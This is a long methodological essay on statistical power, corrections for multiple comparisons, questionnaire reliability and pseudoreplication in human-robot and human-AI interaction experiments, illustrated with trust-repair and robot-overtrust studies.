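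A power analysis can also take its assumed effect size from convention. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) and *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of AI assistants that offer help unprompted, both assume a "medium" effect of 0.25 and cite guidelines for HCI. The first uses the f scale and calculates that it needs 30 people, each going through six conditions. The second uses the f² scale and calculates that it needs 27. According to Ortloff and colleagues, a medium within-subjects effect at CHI is about 0.26 on the f scale but only 0.11 on the f² scale. An effect of 0.25 is therefore a reasonable assumption in the first study but more than twice the typical effect in the second.

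A study's total sample can look adequate even when its groups are small. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) used an effect from an earlier experiment to calculate that it needed 296 people, and ended up with 332. With 18 conditions, that was about 18 people in each. This may be enough for the interaction the researchers planned to test, but a comparison of any two conditions would have at least 80% power only for effects of about d = 0.96 or larger.

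Researchers in other recent studies started from the size of effect they wanted to be able to detect. For *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), the researchers explicitly rejected rules of thumb. The topic was too new for a good estimate of the effect, so they planned for a d of 0.35, which takes 130 people per condition. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of people who hand their thinking over to AI assistants, used 0.30 as the smallest effect of interest and analysed 704 people in five conditions. Its sample size calculation assumed a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have needed about 880 people.

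*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used a pilot study with 57 people to help choose its sample size. The researchers built a statistical model of how participants change their minds from the pilot data, but replaced the effects they had found with values they considered plausible. They then simulated experiments of different sizes and settled on 300 participants. Replacing the effects avoids basing the sample size on an exaggerated pilot result, although the plausible values are still a judgement.

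### When 26 people are enough

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the best-known experiments on trust in robots, which had only 26 participants. A robot first guided each participant in an ordinary situation. Then a fire alarm went off, artificial smoke appeared, and the participant had to decide whether to follow the robot. All of them followed it, even though half had just seen it guide them badly.

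If the true share of people who would follow the robot in this situation is p, the probability that all 26 participants follow it is p²⁶. This probability is about 2.5% when p is 87% and smaller when p is lower, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 100%. A sample of 26 is enough to conclude that most people like these participants would follow this robot in this building.

The experiment is less precise about the effect of the robot's earlier mistakes, because that comparison has only 13 people in each group. Everyone followed the robot, so the estimated difference is zero, but a standard confidence interval runs from about −23 to +23 percentage points. The mistakes could have made a fifth of people unwilling to follow the robot without the experiment detecting it.

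The main weakness is uncertainty about how far the result applies elsewhere, which a larger sample would not fix. Participants may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger, or that someone had checked that the robot worked. Another 200 volunteers in the same corridor could have made the same assumptions. Members of the same research group had earlier found the opposite in virtual emergencies, where most people refused to use a robot that had already guided them badly. This difference suggests that the setting matters a great deal.

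Later work sometimes drops this qualification. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues begin the abstract of *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020) by stating that humans tend to overtrust emergency robots. One of them, Alan Wagner, also worked on the 2016 experiment. A study of 26 people can show that overtrust happens and can be very common in one setting, but showing that it is a general human tendency takes experiments with other robots, buildings and people.

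### Why samples stay small

Most robot experiments take one participant at a time. If a session with the parcel robot lasts 45 minutes, the researcher's 60 participants take 45 hours of lab time, and the 200 she needs to detect a d of 0.4 would take 150 hours. Someone has to supervise every session and repair the robot when it breaks. Online studies avoid most of this work. In Caine's audit, the median sample was 15 people for in-person studies and 77 for remote ones. A video of a robot is easier to show to hundreds of people, but watching a robot make a mistake on a screen may not affect trust the way standing next to the robot does.

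Lack of money is probably not the only reason samples are small. Caine found no significant difference in sample size between studies that acknowledged funding and studies that did not. In-person studies with funding averaged 19 participants, and those without averaged 17. The comparison is crude because it treats large and small grants the same, but it suggests that researchers with funding don't automatically spend it on more participants. Researchers also have little reason to recruit 120 people if a conference regularly accepts studies with 12.

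Some populations are hard to recruit, such as surgeons and astronauts (Caine) or older people (Bartlett and colleagues). Bartlett and colleagues accept underpowered studies of such groups, and also small studies that explore a new topic or prepare for a larger study. They ask researchers to report the power they achieved, explain why they could not recruit more people, and avoid strong claims. They also oppose a fixed threshold below which editors should reject a study. Caine agrees, and adds that reviewers sometimes complain about a small sample when they dislike a paper for other reasons.

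Small studies also raise an ethical objection, because participants give up their time and a study that is unlikely to answer its question may waste it. Bartlett and colleagues point out that this concern is greatest for children and vulnerable people, who are also among the hardest to recruit. They would leave the decision to an ethics committee and give it the power analysis.

When the number of people is fixed, researchers can sometimes repeat the study. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) depended on the size of a university class, so the researchers ran the study twice and looked for trends that appeared both times. This guards against a fluke in a single class, but it is a poor way to detect a modest effect. If each run had 30% power and the researchers required a significant result in both, they would succeed only 9% of the time. Analysing the two classes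 together would give them a better chance. They also had too few students for a control group without the AI assistant, which a second run does not fix.

The argument that small studies are stepping stones depends on someone being able to combine them later, which requires each paper to report at least the average, the spread and the number of people in every condition. Most of the meta-analyses that Leichtmann and colleagues reviewed reported that studies were missing statistical details, and some had to leave studies out as a result.

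## Testing many conditions and many outcomes

After making a mistake, a robot can apologise, explain what went wrong, deny responsibility or promise to do better. Researchers call these trust-repair strategies and often test several in one experiment. In *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, Esterwood and Robert found 22 studies of trust repair by robots, 13 of which examined more than one strategy.

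The parcel researcher could extend her experiment in the same way. In five conditions, the robot drops the parcel and then stays silent, apologises, explains, denies or promises. She also measures four outcomes: trust, liking, willingness to work with the robot again, and whether people follow its next recommendation. Five conditions form 10 pairs, so comparing every pair on every outcome takes 40 tests. Even if nothing the robot says has any effect, she should expect about 5% of these tests, or two, to be significant.

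### How false positives accumulate

When a null hypothesis is true, a single test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − alpha. If she runs m independent tests of true null hypotheses, the probability that all of them avoid one is (1 − alpha)^m. The probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests is called the family-wise error rate, and here it is:

1 − (1 − alpha)^m

With alpha at 5%, the rate is 23% for five tests (the example in *Crisis Ahead?*), 40% for ten and 87% for forty.

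*Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes a study that looked for links between people's star signs and more than 200 diseases. The study found that Leos were significantly more likely to be hospitalized for gastrointestinal bleeding, and Sagittarians for a broken upper arm.

The 87% figure assumes that the tests are independent, but the parcel researcher's tests overlap. She compares the apology, the explanation, the denial and the promise with the same silent group. If that group happens to include several grumpy people, all four messages look good at once. Overlap among the ten comparisons on a single outcome lowers their family-wise error rate from 40% to about 29%. The outcomes overlap too, since people who trust a robot also tend to like it. The rate for all 40 tests would be about 29% if the four outcomes were perfectly correlated and about 74% if they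 were unrelated, so the true rate is somewhere in between.

This overlap justifies a milder correction, but she still needs one, because even 29% is almost six times the 5% she meant to accept. The expected number of false positives is also still two. Correlated tests produce false positives in fewer studies, but those studies tend to have several at once. If a few generous people land in the apology group, she may find that apologies raise trust, liking and willingness to work with the robot. She may then present these as three findings that support each other, even though the same chance difference between the groups produced all three.

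### Tests hidden in a factorial design

Researchers often run more tests than they realise because their software runs several with one command. A 2×2×2 experiment might vary whether a robot apologises, whether its error is small or large, and whether it looks human or mechanical. A standard analysis of variance tests each of the three factors, the three interactions between two factors, and the interaction of all three. Those seven tests have a family-wise error rate of about 30%. Repeating the analysis for four outcomes brings the total to 28 tests.

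The planned study of humorous apologies by Kim and colleagues has a 2×2 design, with one test for each of three hypotheses: that the type of apology affects trust recovery, that the size of the error does, and that the two interact. The plan sets alpha at 5% and mentions no correction, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 14% if none of the effects exist. The team will also measure trust, people's experience of the interaction and their intention to use the robot again. Running all three tests on all four outcomes would make 12 tests and raise that chance to as much as 46%. All three hypotheses are about trust recovery, so the higher chance matters only if the team also draws conclusions from the other outcomes.

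### Five ways to correct

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides alpha by the number of tests. With ten tests and an alpha of 0.05, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.005. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most 5%, because it can't exceed the sum of the ten separate chances, each at most 0.5%. This limit holds whether or not the tests are correlated, but the correction is stricter than necessary when the correlation is strong.

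Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never less powerful. She sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with alpha/10, the next with alpha/9, the next with alpha/8, and so on. She stops at the first p-value above its limit and treats that one and the rest as nonsignificant. The limits can loosen because Bonferroni's division by ten allows for all ten null hypotheses being true. Once she has rejected one, either she has already made an error or at most nine of them are true. There is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's method, except that it makes the sample size easier to plan.

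The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. She again sorts the p-values, but now the limit for each is 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. She checks them from largest to smallest until she finds one within its limit. That result and all those with smaller p-values are significant.

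To compare the three methods, suppose she had tested ten ratings of the robot, such as "honest" and "reliable", in the original two-group experiment. The p-values are invented.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
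| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without correction, seven results are significant. Two remain significant under Bonferroni's method and three under Holm's, where 0.006 is just within its limit and 0.021 is not. Six remain significant under Benjamini-Hochberg. The largest p-value within its limit under that method is 0.028, so every result above it in the table also counts as significant, including 0.021, which is slightly over its own limit.

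Benjamini-Hochberg keeps more results than Holm's method because its guarantee is weaker. Holm's method limits the risk of any false positive among a researcher's findings to 5%. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the share of false positives among her findings to 5% on average over many such studies, provided the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. It suits screening, such as picking a few promising messages out of forty for a follow-up experiment. Holm's method is safer if a company or regulator will act on each finding separately.

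Tukey's and Dunnett's methods compare groups on a single outcome. Both limit the family-wise error rate, and they are less strict than Bonferroni's because they account for the overlap between comparisons.

Tukey's method compares every group with every other. It is based on how far apart the highest and lowest group averages tend to be when the conditions have no effect. With five large groups, that gap exceeds 2.73 standard errors in only 5% of experiments, so the researcher treats any two groups that differ by more than that as significantly different. The threshold would be 1.96 without correction and 2.81 with Bonferroni's method for ten tests.

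Dunnett's method compares several groups with one control group. If she only wants to know which messages work better than silence, she has four comparisons instead of ten, and the limit falls to 2.44 standard errors. She can cut the number of participants by about another 10% by making the silent group twice as large as each of the others, since every comparison uses it. Neither method corrects for the number of outcomes, so she would also have to divide alpha by four to cover all four outcomes.

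### Why a significant F test is not enough

An analysis of variance usually begins with an F test, which checks whether the group averages differ by more than chance would explain. If the F test is significant, some researchers then compare all the pairs without correction. With three groups, this still limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. If all three conditions have the same effect, the F test gives a false positive only 5% of the time. If one condition differs from the other two, only the comparison between those two can give a false positive, and it does so at most 5% of the time.

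With five groups, requiring a significant F test before running uncorrected pairwise tests can be poor protection against false positives. Suppose that denying the mistake destroys people's trust, while silence, apology, explanation and promise all leave trust at the same level. The F test will almost certainly be significant because of the denial. The other four conditions form six pairs, and testing these without correction gives about a 20% chance of finding at least one difference that doesn't exist. The researcher would be right that the conditions differ, but she might wrongly report that apologies work better than promises.

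### The price in participants

With a stricter significance threshold, the researcher needs more people to keep the same power. The sample size formula from earlier still applies, with a larger number in place of 1.96. The table shows the result for a medium effect (d = 0.5) with Bonferroni's correction. The last column gives the power of each test if she applies the correction but keeps 63 people per group.

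| Tests | Alpha for each test | People per group for 80% power | Total for five groups | Power with 63 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63 | 315 | 80% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 89 | 445 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 107 | 535 | 50% |
| 40 | 0.125% | 132 | 660 | 34% |

The number of people needed per group rises slowly with the number of tests. Going from one test to forty roughly doubles it, and going from ten to forty adds only 25 people per group. Extra conditions increase the total sample more than the correction does, because each one needs a full group. If a researcher can recruit only 150 people, splitting them into two groups gives her about 86% power to detect a medium difference. Splitting them into five groups of 30 gives her 48% power for any one pair, and correcting for 40 tests lowers that to about 10%.

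She can avoid most of this increase in sample size by deciding in advance which questions matter. She might name trust as her primary outcome, label the other three exploratory, and plan two comparisons, or contrasts: the four spoken responses together against silence, and apology against explanation. She would test each at 2.5%. Comparing apology with explanation takes about 76 people per group, or 380 in total, instead of 660. Comparing the four spoken responses with silence would take only about 48 per group, because it pools the people in four conditions. But with pooling, a harmful denial could cancel out the benefit of a good apology. If she only wants to know whether an apology raises trust, she needs just two groups of 63, or 126 people, and no correction.

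Kim and colleagues plan to recruit 160 people and expect to keep 128. Correcting for their three tests would require about 168 people. Even without correction, 128 people are enough to detect the interaction only if it is large.

### Whether to correct at all

Some methodologists think researchers correct for multiple comparisons too often. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that they shouldn't do it at all. Correction reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and in his view the case for doing it routinely assumes that chance is the default explanation for what researchers observe. Because scientists expect to find regularities in nature, he would rather they follow some false leads than miss real ones. Correction can also seem arbitrary, since testing a promise as well as an apology can make the apology's effect on trust nonsignificant even though the data on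 apologies are the same.

The psychologist Mark Rubin took a more limited position in 2021, arguing that the need for correction depends on the claim. If the researcher claims that apologies raise trust, based only on comparing apology with silence on the trust scale, the false-positive rate for that claim is 5% however many other tests she runs. If she claims that robots can repair trust by saying something, and would accept success with any of four messages as support, she has four chances of a false positive and should correct. If she claims that apologies raise both trust and reliance, and requires both results to be significant, she needs no correction because a false claim has to pass two tests. However, this requirement reduces power, since two independent tests with 80% power each will both succeed only 64% of the time.

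By this standard, Kim and colleagues can test each of their three hypotheses at 5% and report three separate answers. But if they would claim that humour matters after finding either a main effect of humour or an interaction between humour and error size, they have two chances of a false positive, which raises the rate for that claim to almost 10%.

Rubin's distinction is persuasive but hard to apply to a finished paper. A researcher who runs 40 tests and puts the two significant ones in her abstract can describe each as a separate claim with a 5% error rate. But she chose those claims because they were significant, so in effect she would have reported any of the 40 that succeeded. A reader usually can't tell whether she would have written about apologies and trust if a different comparison had been significant. Naming the main comparison before collecting data removes this doubt.

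Schrum and colleagues recommend that HRI researchers always correct for multiple comparisons. Because corrections can hide real effects, they also recommend reporting effect sizes and confidence intervals. They cite other researchers who would report these instead of correcting. Reporting both helps readers see how large and how uncertain each effect is, but it doesn't remove the multiple comparisons problem. If a paper reports ten independent 95% intervals, the chance that all ten contain the true value is only about 60%, and a reader who looks for the intervals that exclude zero is running ten uncorrected tests.

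### What audits have found

Schrum and colleagues reviewed 110 papers from the HRI conferences of 2016 to 2019 that used Likert-type questionnaires, in which people rate how much they agree with statements. On average, 11% of the papers tested several questionnaire items that bore on the same hypothesis without correcting for multiple comparisons. Where these papers gave p-values, the team applied a Bonferroni correction and found that on average 40% of each paper's results were not significant afterwards. Some of those results may not have been significant before the correction either, and the average comes from only about a dozen papers. The 11% covers only this kind of multiple testing, so it may miss papers that compared many conditions or many separate scales without correcting.

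The largest count comes from a neighbouring field. For *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, Groß (2020) extracted 431 tests from those studies. Without correction, 54% were significant. With Bonferroni's method, 38% were, so about three in ten of the significant results disappeared. The exact share depends on which tests are corrected together. Groß grouped tests that a study ran on the same sample and factors, even if they used different outcomes, and treated comparisons between pairs of groups as a separate set.

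Groß found that results from studies with low power were the most likely to lose significance after correction, while results from studies with adequate power were robust. This is expected, because a small study that reaches significance usually does so narrowly, and a narrow result can't meet a stricter threshold. When tests of real effects are each corrected for a set of ten, about 23% of the significant results remain significant if the original power was 20%, 40% if it was 50%, and 62% if it was 80%. So a study planned for exactly 80% power on a single test still loses many of its significant results if it contains ten tests. All of the lost results in this calculation are true effects, so failing a correction doesn't show that a result is false.

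Groß also looked for signs that researchers adjust their work to reach significance. There were more p-values just below 0.05 than expected from the studies' power, but only among uncorrected results. Groß suggests that researchers may have reported corrections only when their findings survived them. The pattern supports this explanation, but the analysis was exploratory and combined very different studies, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

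### Trust-repair experiments

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 85 papers published from 2020 to 2023 on apologies by AI systems and robots. Of these, 66 reported experiments on people. The review names low statistical power as one of the field's most prominent limitations and lists ten studies with nonsignificant results as examples. In one study, the groups were so small and varied that random differences between people clearly interfered with the results.

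The review sorts the studies' outcomes under 30 headings, including trust, forgiveness, likeability, warmth and perceived intelligence. Some robots only apologize, while others also accept blame, explain the error or promise to improve. The most common combination of these elements appeared in just six studies. Researchers therefore have many conditions and outcomes to choose from, but few earlier studies tested the same ones.

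Harland and colleagues think many of the nonsignificant studies probably missed a real effect because their samples were too small. A nonsignificant result alone can't establish this, since it would also be expected if the apology had no effect. A meta-analysis of 22 robot studies with 3,763 participants, all comparing trust repair with no repair, provides better evidence. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that the overall effect was statistically significant but small, and that apologies and explanations worked best. Connor Esterwood, one of the two researchers who did the meta-analysis, called the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

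If "small" means a d of about 0.2, comparing each of four messages with silence would take roughly 560 people per group after Bonferroni's correction, or 2,800 in all. The studies in the meta-analysis averaged 171 participants. Ranking the messages against each other requires even larger groups. If an apology has an effect of 0.2 and a promise an effect of 0.1, detecting the difference takes about 1,570 people per group for a single uncorrected test.

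Low power would also explain some of the disagreement between studies. In their literature review, Esterwood and Robert counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust, two in which they did not and one in which they damaged it. If apologies have a real effect and each study has a 50% chance of detecting it, about half of the studies will miss it. Esterwood and Robert also describe two studies that disagreed about whether the timing of an explanation matters. The study with 39 participants found an effect and the one with 18 did not, and they suggest that the difference in sample size may be the reason.

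Esterwood and Robert's earlier experiment, *Do You Still Trust Me?*, spread a small sample of 164 people over eight conditions, with 19 to 24 people in each. Participants worked online with a simulated warehouse robot that picked ten boxes and got three wrong. The robot was either humanlike or a mechanical arm, and it responded to each mistake with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise, depending on the condition. Participants then rated its ability, integrity and benevolence. No condition had the robot stay silent after a mistake, so the experiment could only compare the strategies with each other.

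Comparing two groups of about 20 people gives 80% power only for effects of about d = 0.9 or larger. Combining the two kinds of robot gives about 41 people per strategy, which lowers the smallest effect detectable with the same power to d = 0.62, or 0.77 after correcting for the six pairs of strategies. In this design, an analysis of variance on three outcomes involves nine F tests, and comparing every pair of strategies on each outcome would add 18 more.

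The strategies differed significantly on integrity and benevolence. The paper reports p = 0.03 for integrity, but the F value printed beside it (4.54) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine tests. The interaction between strategy and robot type was also significant for integrity (p = 0.014), but it would not remain so after the correction, and the follow-up comparisons showed only nonsignificant trends. Esterwood and Robert still discuss which strategies suit which robot, though they call their results preliminary and ask for larger samples.

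Another trust-repair experiment tested the same four strategies on 100 participants, or about 25 per strategy. According to its abstract in the research archive CPS-VO, people's attitudes influenced how well the strategies worked, and this influence changed over three successive mistakes and was strongest for promises. Detecting such interactions usually takes several times as many participants as comparing two strategies.

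Esterwood and Robert report five significant differences between pairs of strategies and do not mention correcting for multiple comparisons. If the p-values are uncorrected, a Bonferroni correction for the six pairs on each outcome lowers the significance threshold to 0.0083. Two differences are then no longer significant, the advantage of promises over apologies on integrity (p = 0.025) and of promises over explanations on benevolence (p = 0.028). The other three remain significant, with p-values below 0.005, and in each of them denial is the weaker strategy.

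Later experiments by the same researchers fit this pattern. According to Harland and colleagues, denials were consistently the least effective strategy across the series. The later studies did not replicate the 2021 experiment's other suggestive result, that explanations work better than apologies and promises. Even for integrity, where explanations scored highest, the 2021 experiment reported a significant advantage for them only over denials.

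## Questionnaires, choice of test and reporting

Esterwood and Robert measured integrity and benevolence by questionnaire, as the parcel researcher measures trust. Every questionnaire measures an attitude with some error, which lowers a study's power much as losing participants does.

### From answers to a trust score

An item is a statement that participants rate, such as "I can depend on this robot", rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A Likert scale is a set of items about the same attitude, and the researcher adds up or averages each person's answers to get a score. Many people call the row of seven answer options a Likert scale, but Schrum and colleagues use the term only for the whole set of items.

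A single answer can be a poor guide to what someone thinks. A participant may misread the statement, hesitate between 4 and 5, or consider only one side of trust. Averaging several items cancels out some of these errors. The reliability of a scale is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, from 0 (all error) to 1 (no error). Researchers usually estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to the significance level. Cronbach's alpha rises when people's answers to different items agree more closely and when the scale has more items. By convention, 0.7 is acceptable.

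Random error leaves the gap between two group averages the same on average, but it spreads out the individual scores. Cohen's d divides the gap by that spread, so error makes d smaller:

observed d = true d × √reliability

The required sample size is proportional to 1/d², so it grows in proportion to 1/reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, a true d of 0.5 shrinks to 0.35, and the researcher needs 126 people per group instead of 63. The table shows how adding items raises reliability if every pair of items correlates at 0.4.

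| Items | Reliability | Observed d (true d = 0.5) | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 157 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 110 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 87 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 75 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 71 |

Using four items instead of one takes each participant perhaps ten more seconds and reduces the required sample by 70 people per group. Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four items for something as complex as trust. A researcher who takes her planned effect size from earlier studies with a similar questionnaire shouldn't adjust it for measurement error, because that error has already reduced the d in those studies.

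*ExpressMM* (2026), a study of expressive movements by a mobile robot, reports an alpha of 0.658 for its scale of "trust, safety, and comfort" and calls this acceptable for exploratory research. If alpha is a fair estimate of reliability, a comparison of two groups on that scale would need 96 people per group to detect a true d of 0.5. The parcel researcher's measure of reliance may have even lower reliability, since it is a single choice of bin.

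### Whether the items measure one thing

A high alpha does not show that a scale measures only one attitude. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire researchers use most often to measure trust in AI. It has seven items about trust and five about distrust. They showed each of 1,485 people one video of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other.

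The developers of the questionnaire had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. That model fitted the new data poorly. A model with two separate attitudes fitted better, although it still missed one of the study's cut-offs for a good fit. Cronbach's alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items. The two scores correlated at −0.70, so people who trusted the AI more usually distrusted it less, but with many exceptions. An apology might therefore make people less suspicious of a robot without making them more confident in it, and a single average of all 12 items would not show which attitude had changed.

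Wording may explain part of the split. All the distrust items are phrased negatively, and Schrum and colleagues point out that disagreeing with a negative statement isn't quite the same as agreeing with a positive one. Using only positive statements is also a problem, because people tend to agree with whatever they read. They cite a study in which 60% of participants agreed with a statement and 60% also agreed with its opposite. Random assignment spreads this tendency evenly across conditions, so it shouldn't create a false difference between them. But the tendency can still inflate overall trust scores, which matters for a claim that people trust robots too much.

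Some questionnaire items make little sense for a robot. In *Can you trust your trust measure?* (2021), Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues let some participants mark items "not applicable" and found no significant difference in average trust scores. They warn that participants may still have understood the questions differently. In 2026, Saad, Roesler and colleagues introduced the HRI Scale Database, which contains reviews and ratings of existing questionnaires so that researchers can choose a validated one.

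### An audit of questionnaires in robot research

Schrum and colleagues found that only 3 of the 110 papers in their four-year audit combined a properly designed scale with proper testing. Besides uncorrected multiple comparisons, they counted the following faults. Some percentages are four-year averages.

| Fault | Share of papers | Likely effect on conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Too few items, no Cronbach's alpha or an unclear design | 37% | Low or unknown reliability |
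| Calling a single item a Likert scale | 29% | Overstates the quality of the measure |
| Parametric tests on single items without checking for skew or stating assumptions | 21% | Disputed, often small |
| No report of checking a test's assumptions | 56% | Unknown, often small |
| Averages and standard deviations for single items | 31% | Disputed, often small |

A paper failed the audit if it had any of these faults, and the most common was failing to report a check. The figure of 3 in 110 is therefore weak evidence of how many findings are wrong. Schrum and colleagues say that their analysis does not refute any paper's conclusions, and admit to having made some of the same mistakes. The design faults are the most worrying because no choice of test can make up for a questionnaire that measures trust badly.

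### Whether the choice of test matters

Parametric tests, such as the t-test and analysis of variance, compare averages. Averaging treats the step from 3 to 4 on a questionnaire item as equal to the step from 6 to 7, but the answers only have an order, and people may not see the steps as equal. Nonparametric tests mostly avoid this assumption by comparing ranks.

Norman (2010), in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*, defends using parametric tests on Likert ratings. According to *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, Norman used real and simulated data to show that these tests work on such ratings and are generally more robust than nonparametric tests. A simulation study, *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, also found that parametric tests perform well on rating scales, with modestly less power than on continuous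 measurements.

Schrum and colleagues cite exceptions, including simulations in which the t-test gave too many false positives with samples of 5 to 15, and others in which skewed answers caused errors. Many robot studies have groups of that size, so this concern is realistic for single items. Schrum and colleagues accept parametric tests for multi-item scales if the tests' other assumptions hold.

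Rank tests are not always a safe alternative. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) points out that one popular method, the aligned rank transform, first averages the raw answers, so it makes the assumption researchers hoped to avoid. The paper recommends ordinal regression, which assumes that each person has an underlying level of trust and estimates the thresholds between adjacent answers from the data.

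The choice of test is most likely to change a conclusion when answers cluster at one end of the scale. Suppose people rate their trust in a robot at an average of 6.6 out of 7 after a small error and 4.0 after a large one. An apology that increases underlying trust equally in both cases can raise the average rating by at most 0.4 points after the small error, but might raise it by a full point after the large one. An analysis of variance could then produce a significant interaction between apology and error size only because ratings cannot go above 7.

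Using a significance test to check another test's assumptions is of limited use. *ExpressMM* tested whether answers to each item followed a bell curve, found that most did not, and switched to nonparametric tests. Whole-number answers never follow a bell curve exactly, so a large enough sample will always fail this check, but a small sample can pass it despite serious skew. It is better to look at the distribution and see whether two reasonable tests agree. Scharowski and colleagues did this when they compared how risky the videos seemed, and an analysis of variance and a rank test led to the same conclusion.

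### Counting judgements as people

Suppose 40 people each watch 50 clips of robots and rate how trustworthy each robot seems, after a researcher has told half of them that some of the robots lie. The 2,000 ratings are not independent, because a person who rates one robot generously tends to rate the others generously too. Treating them as independent is a mistake that *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls pseudoreplication. The paper says that the person is the unit, however many events each one contributes.

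The design effect measures how much information the overlap costs. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for students taught in groups, and it also works for ratings grouped by person:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. With m at 50 and ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the 2,000 ratings carry about as much information as 340 independent ones. Showing each person more clips soon stops helping, because 40 people can never provide more information than 400 independent ratings would (40/ρ).

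If the researcher analyses all 2,000 ratings as if they were independent, her standard error is too small by a factor of √5.9, or about 2.4. If the warning has no effect, she has about a 42% chance of a significant result instead of 5%. The simplest remedy is to average each person's ratings and compare the 20 averages in one group with the 20 in the other.

This formula applies when each person is in only one condition. In a within-subjects design, differences in how generously people rate cancel out. Scharowski and colleagues used such a design, but the degrees of freedom they report show that they analysed 2,970 responses from 1,485 people as if each came from a different person. That mistake probably made their tests comparing trustworthy with untrustworthy AI too conservative, and the differences were very large anyway.

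### Clips are a sample too

The researcher probably wants to draw conclusions about robots in general, but her 50 clips are only a sample of those she could have made. Suppose 25 show robots that apologise and 25 show different robots that stay silent. If the apologising robots happen to have nicer voices, recruiting more people will not remove that advantage. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) argues that researchers seldom account for this kind of variation between stimuli, despite many warnings.

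If the clips' true average ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, chance variation in which clips she chose gives the difference between the two sets a standard error of 0.14 points. Even with unlimited participants, she would have 80% power only for a true difference of at least 0.4 points. Ignoring the variation between clips also causes false positives. If she recruits enough people to reduce the standard error from all other sources to 0.05 points and treats that as the total, she has about a 51% chance of a significant result even if apologies have no effect.

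A mixed model can account for both people and clips. In its simplest form, it treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + effect of the condition + this person's tendency + this clip's tendency + leftover error

The model treats the tendencies of people and clips as random draws from two wider populations and estimates how much they vary within each. The standard error for the effect of the condition therefore includes the uncertainty from generalizing to new people and new clips.

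*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a large-scale example of this. With the help of different kinds of AI-generated explanations, 1,277 people made 14,789 judgements of 678 texts, some written by humans and some by AI. The researchers fitted a model with a random term for each person and each text. With so many texts, a few odd ones have little influence on the result.

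Random terms for people's general tendencies may not be enough. Some participants may be much better at judging human texts than AI texts, and others the reverse, but the model in that study has no term for such differences. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) warn that leaving out differences in how people respond to conditions can produce far too many false positives. Here the risk is mainly in comparisons between human and AI texts, including whether an explanation helps more with one than the other.

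*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think before accepting an AI system's writing. Every participant completed the same five tasks. The statistical model treats participants as a random sample but the tasks as fixed. This is reasonable because five tasks are too few to show how much tasks vary, but it means the statistical results apply only to those five.

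The parcel experiment uses one robot, one mistake and one wording of the apology. No analysis can estimate from a single example how much apologies vary, so her confidence interval applies only to this apology by this robot.

Generalising to new people is also difficult if readers don't know where the participants came from. *What and How Are We Reporting in HRI?* (Cordero, Groechel and Matarić, 2022) reviewed 236 studies from three years of the HRI conference. Of these, 139 did not report how they recruited participants, 118 did not report what they paid them, and 62 did not report gender.

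### When a difference is not significant

A nonsignificant result often means only that the study was too small to show whether there is an effect. With 50 people per group and an observed d of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the data are compatible with no effect, a slightly harmful one, or one larger than Cohen's medium (0.5). *The Continued Prevalence of Dichotomous Inferences at CHI* (Besançon and Dragicevic, 2019) describes the error of treating such a result as a sign that there is no effect, which some researchers do even when p is 0.06.

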